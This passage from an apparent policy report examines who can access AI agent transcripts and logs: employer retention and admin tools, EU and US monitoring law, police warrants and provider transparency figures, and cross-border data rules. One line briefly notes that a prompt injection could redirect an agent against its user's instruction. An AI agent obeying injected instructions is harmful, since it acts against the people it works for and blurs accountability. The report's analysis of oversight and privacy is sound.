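| Claude Enterprise | Prompts, replies, files, tool calls and tool results | Text: indefinitely by default, unless she deletes a chat. Activity log: six years | Usually the organisation's primary owner | Information about access at account set-up |
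| Gemini app | Prompts and replies | 1 to 36,500 days, or indefinitely, as the employer chooses | Authorised Vault users | A deleted chat disappears from her view even if Vault keeps it |

OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* describes a notice that an administrator may access, export, retain or delete an employee's conversations. This is a general warning and doesn't tell employees when someone has read their conversations.

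In June 2026, Google (2026) added retention rules and legal holds for the Gemini app, which override employees' own settings. If an employee deletes a chat that a rule covers, Google hides it from her but keeps it. The rules also apply to temporary chats, according to Google's *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App*. Anthropic's compliance interface still lists a chat after an employee deletes it, along with the deletion date, but nobody can recover the content. An employer can keep the content by copying chats before they are deleted. It can also use inference hooks, described in Anthropic's *Compliance API*, which send each prompt to the employer's security server before the model processes it.

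Prompts can stay on file for longer than the number of days set in a retention rule. Google's *Retain Gemini app messages with Vault* explains that the period starts with the last message in a conversation. Under a 90-day rule, the first prompt in a conversation that lasts a year is therefore kept for about 15 months. Under a 30-day rule in Microsoft's software, a prompt that an employee deletes on day 10 remains searchable until roughly day 32 to 38, because the deletion process runs only every few days.

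All four products have gaps. Google's new rules don't cover Gemini inside Gmail or Docs. Anthropic's interface omits Claude Code sessions that run through Amazon Bedrock, and by default it cuts off each tool reply at 10,000 bytes. OpenAI says its Atlas browser produces no compliance logs. Microsoft's *Configure and verify compliance governance* warns that eDiscovery won't find an agent's own records unless the investigator names the agent as a source. Even then, Microsoft supports eDiscovery only for exchanges between agents and people, while its audit log also covers exchanges between agents and tools. If the pump manufacturer ran its purchasing agent on Microsoft's system, its lawyers could find the employee's order for bearings but might have only an audit entry for the supplier directory's reply.

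### Why these records reveal more than e-mail

An agent's transcript can contain questions and drafts that never reach an e-mail archive, which holds sent messages. Suppose the employee who ordered the bearings asks her agent whether the company can dismiss her over the wrong payment. She has it find her contract, drafts an angry letter to her manager, softens it, and sends nothing. The transcript still contains her question, both drafts and whatever the agent read in the contract.

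Agents that operate a computer also record the screen. In preview documentation for its Copilot Studio service, Microsoft describes logs with a replayable series of screenshots, the position and time of each action, the websites and programs the agent opened, and the credentials it used. The logs expire after seven days by default, but a company can keep them forever. It can also store them without screenshots, but the agent's ordinary transcript will still contain screenshots.

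OpenAI's Computer History feature records the employee's own actions. According to 9to5Mac, it captures clicks, typing and switches between apps on a Mac and turns them into memories that ChatGPT can use. The employee has to opt in, and at a business, an administrator has to allow the feature first. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the event files stay on the Mac for up to 48 hours, but the memories remain there as unencrypted text until she deletes them. Other programs running under her account may be able to read the memories. On a company laptop, that could include software the employer installed.

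### Whose act the log records

If an agent works under an employee's account, a log entry with her name on it shows whose permissions the agent used, but not what she asked it to do. She might ask for a summary of her inbox, and the agent might open a confidential message about a colleague's pay. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) introduced a log event for this situation that names Gemini as the application that opened the message. Without that information, an investigator could easily conclude that she had opened it herself.

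When people share an agent, the log can name the wrong person. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that agents in Slack generally use a shared connection or one that the agent's builder set up, because Slack can't pause a run for each user to sign in. If an engineer built the purchasing agent with his own login, and the employee asked it for bearings in a Slack channel, the purchasing system might record the order under the engineer's name. To link the order to her, the manufacturer would need the Slack message and the trace of that run.

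Activity records are more useful to employers when they identify the agent and the person in separate fields. When a scheduled Cowork task runs in the cloud, Anthropic's record marks the session as the agent's and names the person who started it. A manager considering disciplining that person should still read the instruction the person gave, in case a prompt injection redirected the agent.

### Legal limits in Europe

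The leading European case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in charge of sales, had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned private use of its computers. For about a week it recorded his messages, including some to his fiancée and brother, and then dismissed him. By 11 votes to 6, the Court held that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life. They hadn't established whether the company had told him in advance that it might read the content of his messages, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

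The Court considers how far the monitoring went, what reasons the employer had, how it affected the employee and what safeguards existed. Reading content needs a stronger reason than recording who wrote to whom and when. For agents, this is roughly the difference between reading the transcript and reading the audit log. A notice like OpenAI's helps an employer show that it gave a warning, but it probably wouldn't justify reading one employee's chats for a month because her manager was curious.

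In Germany, an employer also needs the agreement of its works council, the staff's elected body, before introducing technology that can monitor employees' conduct or performance. The Hamburg labour court applied this rule to ChatGPT in January 2024. The employer had let staff use ChatGPT in a browser through private accounts, and the works council asked the court to order the employer to block the site. The court refused, partly because the employer couldn't see what staff did in those accounts. An employer can see what staff do in accounts it manages, so a works council could very probably insist on rules about who may search them. In France, a court in Nanterre suspended a company's new AI tools in February 2025 because it had started a pilot before it finished consulting its staff representatives.

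From December 2027, the AI Act will require employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system. The Act's list of high-risk systems, in Annex III, includes AI that monitors and evaluates people's performance and behaviour at work. Software that read the purchasing agent's transcripts and scored each employee might well be high-risk, even though the agent itself probably isn't.

### Wider latitude in the United States

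American private employers face fewer limits. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts the interception of messages but makes an exception for consent, which employers usually get through a computer-use policy. In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), a federal court in Pennsylvania ruled against a manager who had been dismissed over his e-mails, even though the company had assured its staff that e-mail would stay confidential. The ruling is only one trial court's reading of Pennsylvania law, but it shows that an employer's informal promise may give employees little protection.

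Some states require employers to disclose monitoring. Since 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor electronic communications to tell new employees so in writing. Federal labour law protects employees who organise or discuss their pay with each other, so an employer that searched agent transcripts for discussion of unions could break the law even if every employee had signed the monitoring policy.

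### How employees respond

Some experimental evidence suggests that people use AI less when others can see them using it. For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), David Almog hired 450 American remote workers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. A possible contract extension depended on an evaluator's feedback. The workers followed the recommendations less often and performed worse when the evaluator could see how much they relied on them. The job was short and nobody read any prompts, so the size of the effect in an ordinary office could be quite different.

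Research on older forms of monitoring gives employers little reason to expect a benefit. In a meta-analysis of 94 samples with 23,461 people, Ravid and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that electronic performance monitoring improved performance, and found that it increased stress.

The evidence for a shift to personal accounts is weaker. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 32,000 employees in 47 countries. Some 57% admitted to hiding their use of AI and passing off its work as their own, and more of them used free public tools than tools their employer provided. Fear of monitoring may explain part of this, but so may the lack of an employer-provided tool, and the survey can't separate the two.

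Whatever the employee's motive, the employer usually loses the record. If the employee had asked ChatGPT on her own phone which of the two similarly named suppliers was the right one, the manufacturer could never have found the answer she got. On company devices, the employer may have some record, because Microsoft's retention policies can cover prompts to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek if the employer has set up a policy to capture them.

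OpenAI's account notice warns that a personal account may also come under an employer's control later, when the company claims or verifies its e-mail domain, and that the administrator may then gain access to the account's data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) describe a seven-day grace period, introduced in October, for people who have to migrate or deactivate a personal workspace. An employee who registered with her work address has that week to export her old chats and decide whether to migrate them.

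### Restraining the administrators

The simplest safeguard is to keep the people who run the system from reading its contents. Microsoft didn't let even a global administrator read prompts and replies in the older version of its AI monitoring tool without a separate content-viewer role. Only a workspace owner can grant access to conversation messages, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*. This keeps IT staff from reading conversations out of curiosity, but people who can assign roles may be able to assign one to themselves, so someone else has to review role changes.

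A second approver matters most when one search can cover many people. Google's *Use Vault to search Gemini app* gives a limit of 5,000 named accounts per search. Vault users work in a separate workspace, called a "matter", for each investigation, but the matter doesn't limit what they can search. If the pump manufacturer had 800 employees, one authorised person investigating the bearings could search all of their chats. The manufacturer could require its data protection officer to approve the names, dates and reason first. Anthropic's *Who owns and manages your Claude for Education account* describes a similar check for universities. Content exports are off by default, and the primary owner has to ask Anthropic to enable them. But Anthropic knows little about a university's internal disputes, so it is not an ideal judge of the reason for an export.

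OpenAI also logs every authenticated request to its compliance interface. But it advises employers that want to keep records for more than 30 days to download them continuously. Investigators then search the employer's own archive, and OpenAI's log shows only the downloads, not the searches. The archive therefore needs its own search log, checked by someone other than the people searching. The same applies to the security staff who receive misuse alerts under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

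Investigators who start with metadata can avoid reading most employees' chats. If a confidential price list leaks, the audit log may show that only five people's agents opened it that week, and the investigator can then ask for those five people's chats. Even this narrow search brings in some unrelated material, because a Vault export includes messages from the same conversation for 12 hours before and after each match. Metadata can also reveal sensitive information by itself, as when a file is named "Complaint about my manager".

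Microsoft says in a notice that its tool for reviewing communications replaces usernames with pseudonyms by default, and that an administrator has to approve each investigator. Pseudonyms help against casual prejudice, but they can't hide the identity of someone whose prompt describes her own job.

Whistleblowers are the hardest group to protect. EU law requires companies to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, but if she drafts her report with a workplace assistant, the draft may be in the searchable archive before she submits anything. Locking the chat doesn't help, because OpenAI includes PIN-protected chats in its compliance logs. The employer shouldn't filter the archive for words such as "whistleblower", because the results would be a list of the people the law protects. It would be better to offer a reporting channel outside the managed workspace, and to require any reviewer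 who finds such a draft to stop reading and pass it to an independent lawyer.

The same rule would suit an employee's messages to her own lawyer. In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), New Jersey's highest court protected e-mails that an employee had sent her lawyer from a private webmail account on a company laptop. An employee who used a managed ChatGPT account to prepare for a meeting with her lawyer would have a weaker claim, because the notice told her that her employer might read her chats.

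## How regulators and police obtain agent records

Regulators and police rarely have their own copy of an agent's records, so they must demand one from a company that does. A regulator usually doesn't need to go to court to order a company it supervises to produce records. American police generally need a warrant to get the text of an agent's session from the model provider, but they may be able to get the same text from the deployer with a subpoena.

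### What regulators can demand

Under Article 21(2) of the AI Act, an authority can send the provider of a high-risk system a reasoned request for the system's logs, and the provider must give access to those under its control. This duty begins on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

Article 74 sets out the powers of market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale in the EU. A provider must give them full access to its documentation and to the data it used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. Authorities can see the source code only if they need it to check compliance and other tests haven't settled the question. Article 74 has applied since August 2026, but most of the requirements an authority would check don't apply yet. The article doesn't list the logs of individual runs, so an authority that wanted those would rely on Article 21(2) or on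 its general powers under EU product law.

The authority can learn only what the log contains. If the pump manufacturer's hiring agent logged only times and applicant numbers, the manufacturer could comply fully with a request without revealing why the agent ranked the applicants as it did.

Even a full transcript may not show which step caused a decision. Mahale compared two methods on an artificial four-step run, in which a search result usually determined a later tool call and the other two steps had no effect. One method identifies the step at which the outcome became inevitable, and the other identifies the step whose own action made the difference. The methods picked out different steps in 52 of 60 runs. Models choose their words partly at random, so the second method also requires replaying the run with the same random choices, which ordinary logs seldom record.

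Data protection authorities have broad powers to obtain records that contain personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission would normally lead an investigation of ChatGPT in the EU, because OpenAI's Irish company provides the service there. Article 58 of the GDPR lets the regulator order a controller or processor to supply any information it needs, and lets it obtain access to personal data and premises. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because these powers cover processors, an authority could demand records directly from an orchestration platform, even though the AI Act's log-keeping duties may not apply to it.

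Financial supervisors can also obtain records from a bank's suppliers. Under section 44 of the German Banking Act, BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, can demand information and documents from a bank and from companies to which it has outsourced important work. If a bank's agent assessed loan applications on an outside platform, BaFin could demand the transcripts from the bank and perhaps from the platform.

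US state laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) mostly don't cover deployment logs. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a general reporting deadline of 72 hours. A misdirected payment for bearings would fall far below the threshold of either law. A developer might quote a log in a report, but neither law gives the state a routine right to inspect agent transcripts or sets a retention period for them.

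### The Stored Communications Act, step by step

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs how American police get records from communication and remote computing services. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains that the Act generally forbids these providers to disclose the content of stored communications. None of the Act's exceptions covers civil subpoenas, so the bearings supplier's lawyers would normally have to get the text from the manufacturer.

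Police have five main tools:

| Step | What police need | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | A request to the provider; no judge | No data yet; the provider sets aside a copy for 90 days, renewable for another 90 |
| Subpoena | Relevance to an investigation; usually no judge | Name, address, session times, IP addresses, payment details |
| Court order | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to think the records are relevant and material | Other non-content records, such as detailed usage logs |
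| Warrant | Probable cause, approved by a judge | Content: prompts, outputs, files and, for an agent, tool calls and results |
| Emergency disclosure | A provider's good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury | Whatever the provider thinks the emergency requires; it may refuse |

Suppose police suspect that the company with nearly the same name as the bearings supplier is a fraud. If they sent the model provider a preservation request on day 20, it would save the log, which the provider keeps for 30 days, while police applied for a warrant. A request on day 45 would be too late because the log would already be deleted. A preservation request covers only records that exist when it arrives, so police can't use it to make a provider keep records of future sessions.

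The text of the Stored Communications Act is more permissive than current practice. It lets the government use a subpoena to get content that a provider has stored for 180 days or more, a rule that McCutcheon (2024) criticises. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the content of stored e-mail. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent for content. xAI's policy is more ambiguous and also mentions subpoenas and court orders, according to Pfefferkorn (2026) in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*.

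Content and metadata are harder to separate in agent records. The time of a tool call looks like metadata and the search terms look like content, but the tool's name could be either. The name of a cancer clinic's booking tool, for example, reveals far more than the name of a payment tool.

### Whether the Act covers agents

The Act applies to two kinds of service. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages, and a remote computing service offers the public storage or processing. Congress wrote these definitions when computer services were mostly e-mail or rented processing time.

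Pfefferkorn argues that AI companies fit at least one of the definitions. For more than twenty years, courts have treated messages between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though no human receives them at the other end. A panel of privacy lawyers reached a similar view in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, but acknowledged that a court could disagree because the definitions are outdated. Pervaiz (2026) finds that the same definitions also shape Section 702, the law under which American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications.

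Agent sessions make the question harder. In the bearings run, the employee sent one request and software exchanged everything else. A court would have to decide whether the agent's query to the supplier directory was the employee's communication, the manufacturer's, or a business record of the platform. Treating it as a business record would offer the least protection. The panel also warned that people who use layered agents or outside plug-ins might have a weaker constitutional claim to privacy, because so many companies can see the data.

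The constitutional argument became stronger in June 2026, when the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had conducted a search by obtaining people's location history from Google. The government had relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their privacy interest in information they voluntarily give to a company. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) interprets the decision as a two-part test of how sensitive the data are and whether the person shared them for the company's own use.

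On that reading, different companies' records of the same run could have different protection. Police could probably get the payment service's record without a warrant, because the manufacturer gave the service a payee and an amount to act on, much as a customer does with a bank. The model provider's copy of the employee's prompts looks more like a private document in storage. But *Chatrie* concerned location data, and Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, advise lawyers to combine it with *Warshak*, which concerned the content of messages.

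In *United States v. Heppner*, decided four months before *Chatrie*, a federal judge in New York rejected a fraud defendant's claim that his conversations with Claude were privileged. Jones Day's *Federal Court Rules That a Defendant's Communications With Generative AI* (2026) quotes the court's view that AI users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations with a public platform. Investigators didn't need Anthropic's copy because, according to Saiber's *Federal Court Rules Client's AI-Generated Documents Not Privileged* (2026), about 31 documents containing his queries and the replies were on devices they had seized from his home.

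### Warrants for AI records

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes the first known federal warrant to OpenAI, which concerned a child-exploitation investigation in 2025. Investigators knew the suspect only by an online username, but he had told an undercover officer about two of his ChatGPT prompts and the replies. In one prompt, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant identified the account by that ChatGPT exchange, which took place around 18 April 2025, and ordered OpenAI to disclose the user's names, account credentials, session histories and IP addresses for the month.

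In another case, according to Pfefferkorn, the FBI had already identified the suspect when it served a warrant on xAI and obtained his prompts to its chatbot Grok. The warrant is sealed.

A user who hears about a warrant in time can contest it. In *United States v. Kim*, a securities-fraud case, the defence asked the court in June 2026 to quash a warrant for the defendant's ChatGPT records, arguing that the records would reveal his legal strategy. Inner City Press (2026) reports that the judge told OpenAI not to respond until she had decided. Suarez and Mieczkowski report that she then refused to quash the warrant but left the defendant free to claim privilege over particular items.

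OpenAI's policy is to notify users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids it or in exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency in which notice could be dangerous. But when someone uses an agent, the account holder may be the orchestration platform. OpenAI could notify the platform, and the employee who wrote the prompts might never learn that police had obtained them.

### How many requests providers receive

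The table gives the number of requests for which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed data, out of the number received.

| Provider and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 43 of 57 (75%) | 10 of 13 (77%) | 1 of 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 146 of 224 (65%) | 62 of 75 (83%) | 1 of 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 received | 146 received | 28 received |
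| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 2 of 2 | None received |

OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025 give disclosure figures, but for early 2026 its *Trust & transparency* page gives only the number of requests. Anthropic received seven preservation requests, covering 29 accounts. Microsoft's twice-yearly *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* counts demands for customer data in general, so it can't show how many concerned Copilot.

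Half-yearly requests to OpenAI for content rose about elevenfold in 18 months, to 146, which is still very few for a company of its size. The figures don't separate chats from agent runs. They also exclude American national security demands, which OpenAI reports only as a range, from 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025.

OpenAI's report doesn't explain why it disclosed data for only one of ten emergency requests. One good reason for caution is that criminals have impersonated police officers in emergency requests to get data from other technology companies.

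### Reports that providers make themselves

Providers send the authorities far more records than police ask for, because American law requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material they become aware of. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews them and passes them to the police. OpenAI says the reports may include the illegal content and information about the user and the victim. It made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. Anthropic made 15,079 (Anthropic, 2026).

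When a user seems likely to hurt someone, the Stored Communications Act lets a provider tell the police but doesn't require it to, so each provider sets its own threshold. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI's software flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for violent content. About a dozen employees debated whether to act, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited by The Standard. OpenAI closed the account but didn't alert the police. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people and injured 27.

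O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that reviewers had seen no "credible and imminent planning" in the account. The company had since relaxed its criteria and could now make a referral even if a user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. It would have reported the account under the new criteria. O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after Van Rootselaar's name became public and then shared with the police.

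British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the province's attorney general as saying that the company wouldn't give the chats to her government. Her statement is compatible with O'Leary's letter, because a government preparing a civil lawsuit has different rights from police investigating a crime.

The old threshold was probably too strict, because few people would type out all three parts of a plan. With a looser threshold, police may visit more people who were only venting or writing fiction. OpenAI made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. To judge the threshold, readers would need to know how many referrals led police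 to a real danger.

An agent's record might make some of these decisions easier because it includes actions as well as words. Reviewers could give more weight to a tool call that orders a weapon or books a trip to the victim's town than to a chat about violence, which may be fantasy.

### What a demand on the model provider yields

The retention arrangement largely determines what police can get, even with a valid warrant:

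| Arrangement | What the model provider could hand over | What it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ordinary retention | Account details, up to 30 days of prompts and outputs, and hosted agent sessions the customer hasn't deleted | Older text that no feature stored; the tool servers' own logs |
| Zero data retention | Account and usage records, and any flagged content it kept | The text of ordinary requests |
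| Monitoring data in the customer's storage | Account records and, at OpenAI, the category and severity of an alert | The text, unless the customer shares it |
| Customer-managed keys | Readable text, while the customer lets the provider use the key | Readable text after the customer withdraws permission |

A warrant under the Act covers stored records, so police can't use it to get text that a provider never kept. Police would need a wiretap order, which is harder to get, to capture sessions as they happen. A customer that manages its own encryption keys could be prosecuted for obstruction if it withdrew permission to use them in order to frustrate an investigation. A warrant might also allow OpenAI employees to open the encrypted logs that the company keeps under Private Retention.

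Police may also get more records than they need. If the bearings platform has a single account with the model provider, a warrant for the whole account would expose the transcripts of every company that uses the platform. A judge should limit the warrant to particular sessions, but police would first have to get the session identifiers from the platform or the manufacturer.

This is one reason to start with the deployer, which may hold the full transcript. Prosecutors can usually demand a company's own records with a grand jury subpoena, which doesn't require probable cause. If the company is the victim, it can volunteer them and consent to disclosure by its suppliers. Anthropic asks agencies to approach the customer first where possible, and 2017 guidance from the US Justice Department gave prosecutors similar advice about cloud services.

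Subpoenaing the deployer is riskier when it is the suspect, because the subpoena alerts it to the investigation. Police would do better to send the provider a preservation request first, then search the deployer's premises with a warrant. Under zero data retention, the provider has little to preserve, so the search may be the only chance police have of finding the text.

### How broad access should be

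Police have a reasonable case for wide access. An agent's transcript may be the only evidence of who directed it to commit a fraud, and it may be deleted before the victim complains. A fraudster who deceived one company's purchasing agent has probably tried others, so investigators will want to search many companies' sessions for the same payee.

A warrant for that kind of search is called a reverse warrant. It starts from an action and requires the provider to identify who did it. Civil-liberties lawyers object that it exposes innocent people. Pfefferkorn points out that geofence warrants, which seek data on every phone near a crime scene, grew to more than a quarter of the American warrants Google received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. It also fought a warrant for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the two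 main parties' headquarters before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026). The court in *Chatrie* did not decide what makes a reverse warrant reasonable.

The Sherlock Holmes warrant was narrow because probably only one person had typed that prompt. Agents repeat standard instructions thousands of times, so a search for every agent that looked up a certain supplier could reveal the business dealings of hundreds of companies. In the bearings case, police would do better to ask the suspect's bank who has paid into the account, which would identify the other victims without anyone reading their prompts.

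Another objection is that prompts reveal what people think. Suarez and Mieczkowski cite a Colorado ruling that a warrant for someone's search history requires "scrupulous exactitude" because searching is a form of expression, and they argue that this applies even more strongly to prompts. Prosecutors can fairly reply that a warrant has long been enough to seize a diary. But an agent's transcript also contains tool results that its user never wrote, such as a colleague's e-mail that the agent opened on its own. A warrant could give police the user's instructions and the agent's actions first, and require a further reason to read the tool results.

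Someone must also be able to challenge a demand for records, and if a court forbids the provider to notify the user, the provider may be the only party that can. The ACLU (2026), an American civil-liberties group, argued in a brief to a federal appeals court that the Act lets providers raise their users' interests when they contest court orders. Outside emergencies, a preservation request largely resolves any concern prosecutors may have about delay, because the provider keeps a copy of the evidence during the few weeks of argument.

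## Records that cross borders

A company can store an agent's records in Germany, process them in the United States and answer to courts in both countries. Customers can often choose where a provider stores their text, and sometimes where the model runs. But a court can usually order a company within its jurisdiction to produce any record it controls, wherever the files are, so storing a record in Europe doesn't by itself put it out of reach of an American warrant.

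### What a regional commitment covers

Data residency is a provider's commitment to store, and sometimes process, customer content in a chosen region. OpenAI offers ten regions for its programming interface but runs models in only three of them:

| Region | Stores content there | Runs the model there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes |
| Europe (EEA and Switzerland) | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Some models |
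| Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | Yes | No |

If a customer chooses India, OpenAI stores its content there, but it may process the prompts in another country and store them there temporarily.

Even in Europe, OpenAI's commitment to keep data in the region covers only customer content. OpenAI may keep account details, billing information and usage statistics elsewhere, along with the schema of a structured output (the list of fields a customer wants the model to fill in). A field called "suspected fraud" could reveal something even without the answer. Outside companies that provide tools through MCP apply their own policies.

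Choosing a region can also change how much text OpenAI keeps. A customer that chooses any region outside the United States needs an arrangement such as zero data retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring. When a company moves to the European region, OpenAI therefore usually stops keeping the ordinary 30-day log of the company's prompts and outputs. The company also pays 10% more for newer models.

Anthropic offered fewer choices when it introduced regional controls in early 2026. Customers of its own programming interface could restrict processing to the United States, which was also the only place they could store data. European companies that want regional hosting have usually bought Claude through a cloud company. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS keeps stored data in the region the customer picks but may run the model in another one. A European routing profile keeps requests within Europe, while a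 global profile lets AWS send them to other continents. For Covered Models used through AWS or Google Cloud, Anthropic specifies which company holds the retained text but not the country where it is held.

### The reach of the CLOUD Act

Until 2018, an American provider could argue that a warrant didn't cover data stored abroad, as Microsoft did over e-mails on a server in Dublin. Congress settled the question with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to produce records in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they are stored. An American parent company that can retrieve files from its Irish subsidiary's servers probably controls them. A European provider that does enough business in the United States may also fall under American jurisdiction.

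Police still need a warrant for content, because the Act doesn't lower the standard of proof. The Act also doesn't require providers to decrypt text they have no key for.

A provider can ask a court to quash a demand that conflicts with foreign law. The CLOUD Act's special procedure for this covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as the United Kingdom and Australia. The EU has no such agreement, so a provider with German customers would have to rely on older case law, under which American courts weigh the two countries' interests.

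These agreements also help foreign police. American law generally forbids providers to give the content of communications directly to a foreign government, but an agreement lifts that ban for the partner country. CSIS's *The CLOUD Act and Transatlantic Trust* says the agreements are meant to remove legal conflicts between countries with similar protections for privacy and civil liberties. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), which draws on two workshops with officials, companies and researchers, reports that talks between the EU and the United States were well advanced before the American administration changed in 2025 but have since frozen for political reasons. TechCentral's *US pushes back as the world tries to keep data out* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to push back against foreign concerns about the Act.

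### Article 48 and the transfer framework

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without such an agreement, a provider can still disclose the data if it meets the GDPR's other grounds for transfer. But those grounds are narrow, and the provider may struggle to use them to justify complying with an ordinary fraud warrant. It could then face a contempt ruling in New York for refusing or a GDPR fine for complying.

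Most transfers of agent records do not involve police. When a German company sends prompts to an American model provider, it needs a legal ground for transferring any personal data in them. Many companies rely on the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the European Commission approved in 2023. It lets personal data flow freely to the more than 3,700 American organisations that have joined.

The framework is in force but faces a legal challenge. The EU's Court of Justice annulled both of its predecessors. *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (Wery, 2025) reports that the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the current framework in September 2025. Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought that case, has appealed.

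In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. This created another problem for the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, because the FTC enforces it and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* counts 259 references to the FTC in the EU's decision on the framework and calls on the European Commission to withdraw the decision. The European Data Protection Board asked for a review. At a conference in November, EU and US officials said that the ruling didn't threaten the framework, as Duball reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026).

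If the Court of Justice annulled the framework, companies could switch to standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms the European Commission has approved for transfers. That would work fairly well if the court objected only to the Federal Trade Commission's loss of independence. If it objected to American surveillance, the clauses would be weaker too, because they don't bind intelligence agencies.

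### Direct orders under e-Evidence

The EU objects to American demands for data stored in Europe, but its own E-Evidence Regulation also applies regardless of where a provider stores its data. Since 18 August 2026, authorities in one member state can send orders directly to a service provider's representative in another. The regulation applies in every EU country except Denmark, according to Clifford Chance's *EU e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* (2026).

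Under the EU's e-evidence rules, an authority can order a provider to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, or to produce it, usually within ten days but within eight hours in an emergency. *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) explains that a judge must approve an order to produce content, and that the crime must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison. Fraud qualifies in Germany, where the maximum is five years. Fines for providers that don't comply can reach 2% of worldwide turnover.

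The regulation covers only criminal cases, so the unpaid bearings supplier couldn't use it for a civil claim. It also doesn't authorize intercepting an agent's session in real time.

An authority should normally send a production order to the data's controller. It can approach a processor instead if it can't identify the controller or if contacting the controller might harm the investigation. An authority that wants an agent's transcript would therefore usually ask the deployer first, while a model provider is probably the controller of its own abuse monitoring log.

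Whether the regulation covers AI services depends on the product. It covers communications services, online services that let users communicate with each other, and online services that store or process data for users, if storage is a defining part of the service. *EU e-Evidence* (Judge-Raza, 2026) counts many cloud-hosting and online software services among them. Pinsent Masons reports that the European Commission has classed ChatGPT as an online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. That supports treating ChatGPT as an online service in EU law, but doesn't settle whether storage is a defining part of it. Ershad (2026) finds that generative AI doesn't fully fit the existing legal category of online services.

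The regulation probably covers a hosted agent that saves its sessions to resume them later. It probably doesn't cover a single model request with zero data retention, though there would be little to produce anyway. A supplier directory that only answers searches also seems unlikely to be covered. The regulation expressly excludes financial services.

Authorities had begun issuing requests by late September, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026). But the system depends on national laws that make providers name a representative, and many countries were late to pass them. DFRLab reports that the European Commission opened proceedings against 22 member states in March. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their EU offices, passed its law only on 15 July. Portugal published its law two days after the regulation began to apply and gave providers six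 months to name a representative, according to The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026).

A prosecutor may therefore have the power to issue an order but no representative to send it to. Under OpenAI's policy on government requests, in effect since January 2026, most non-Irish authorities must still go through government channels to reach its Irish company. If e-Evidence covers the service, authorities in other EU countries no longer need to do so.

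Judge-Raza warns that American law may still bar an American provider from disclosing the content of communications, even under a valid EU order. The provider can object, and a court in the country that issued the order then weighs the interests of both countries. A preservation order largely avoids this conflict because it doesn't require disclosure, so prosecutors should send one first.

### Log-keeping rules in India and China

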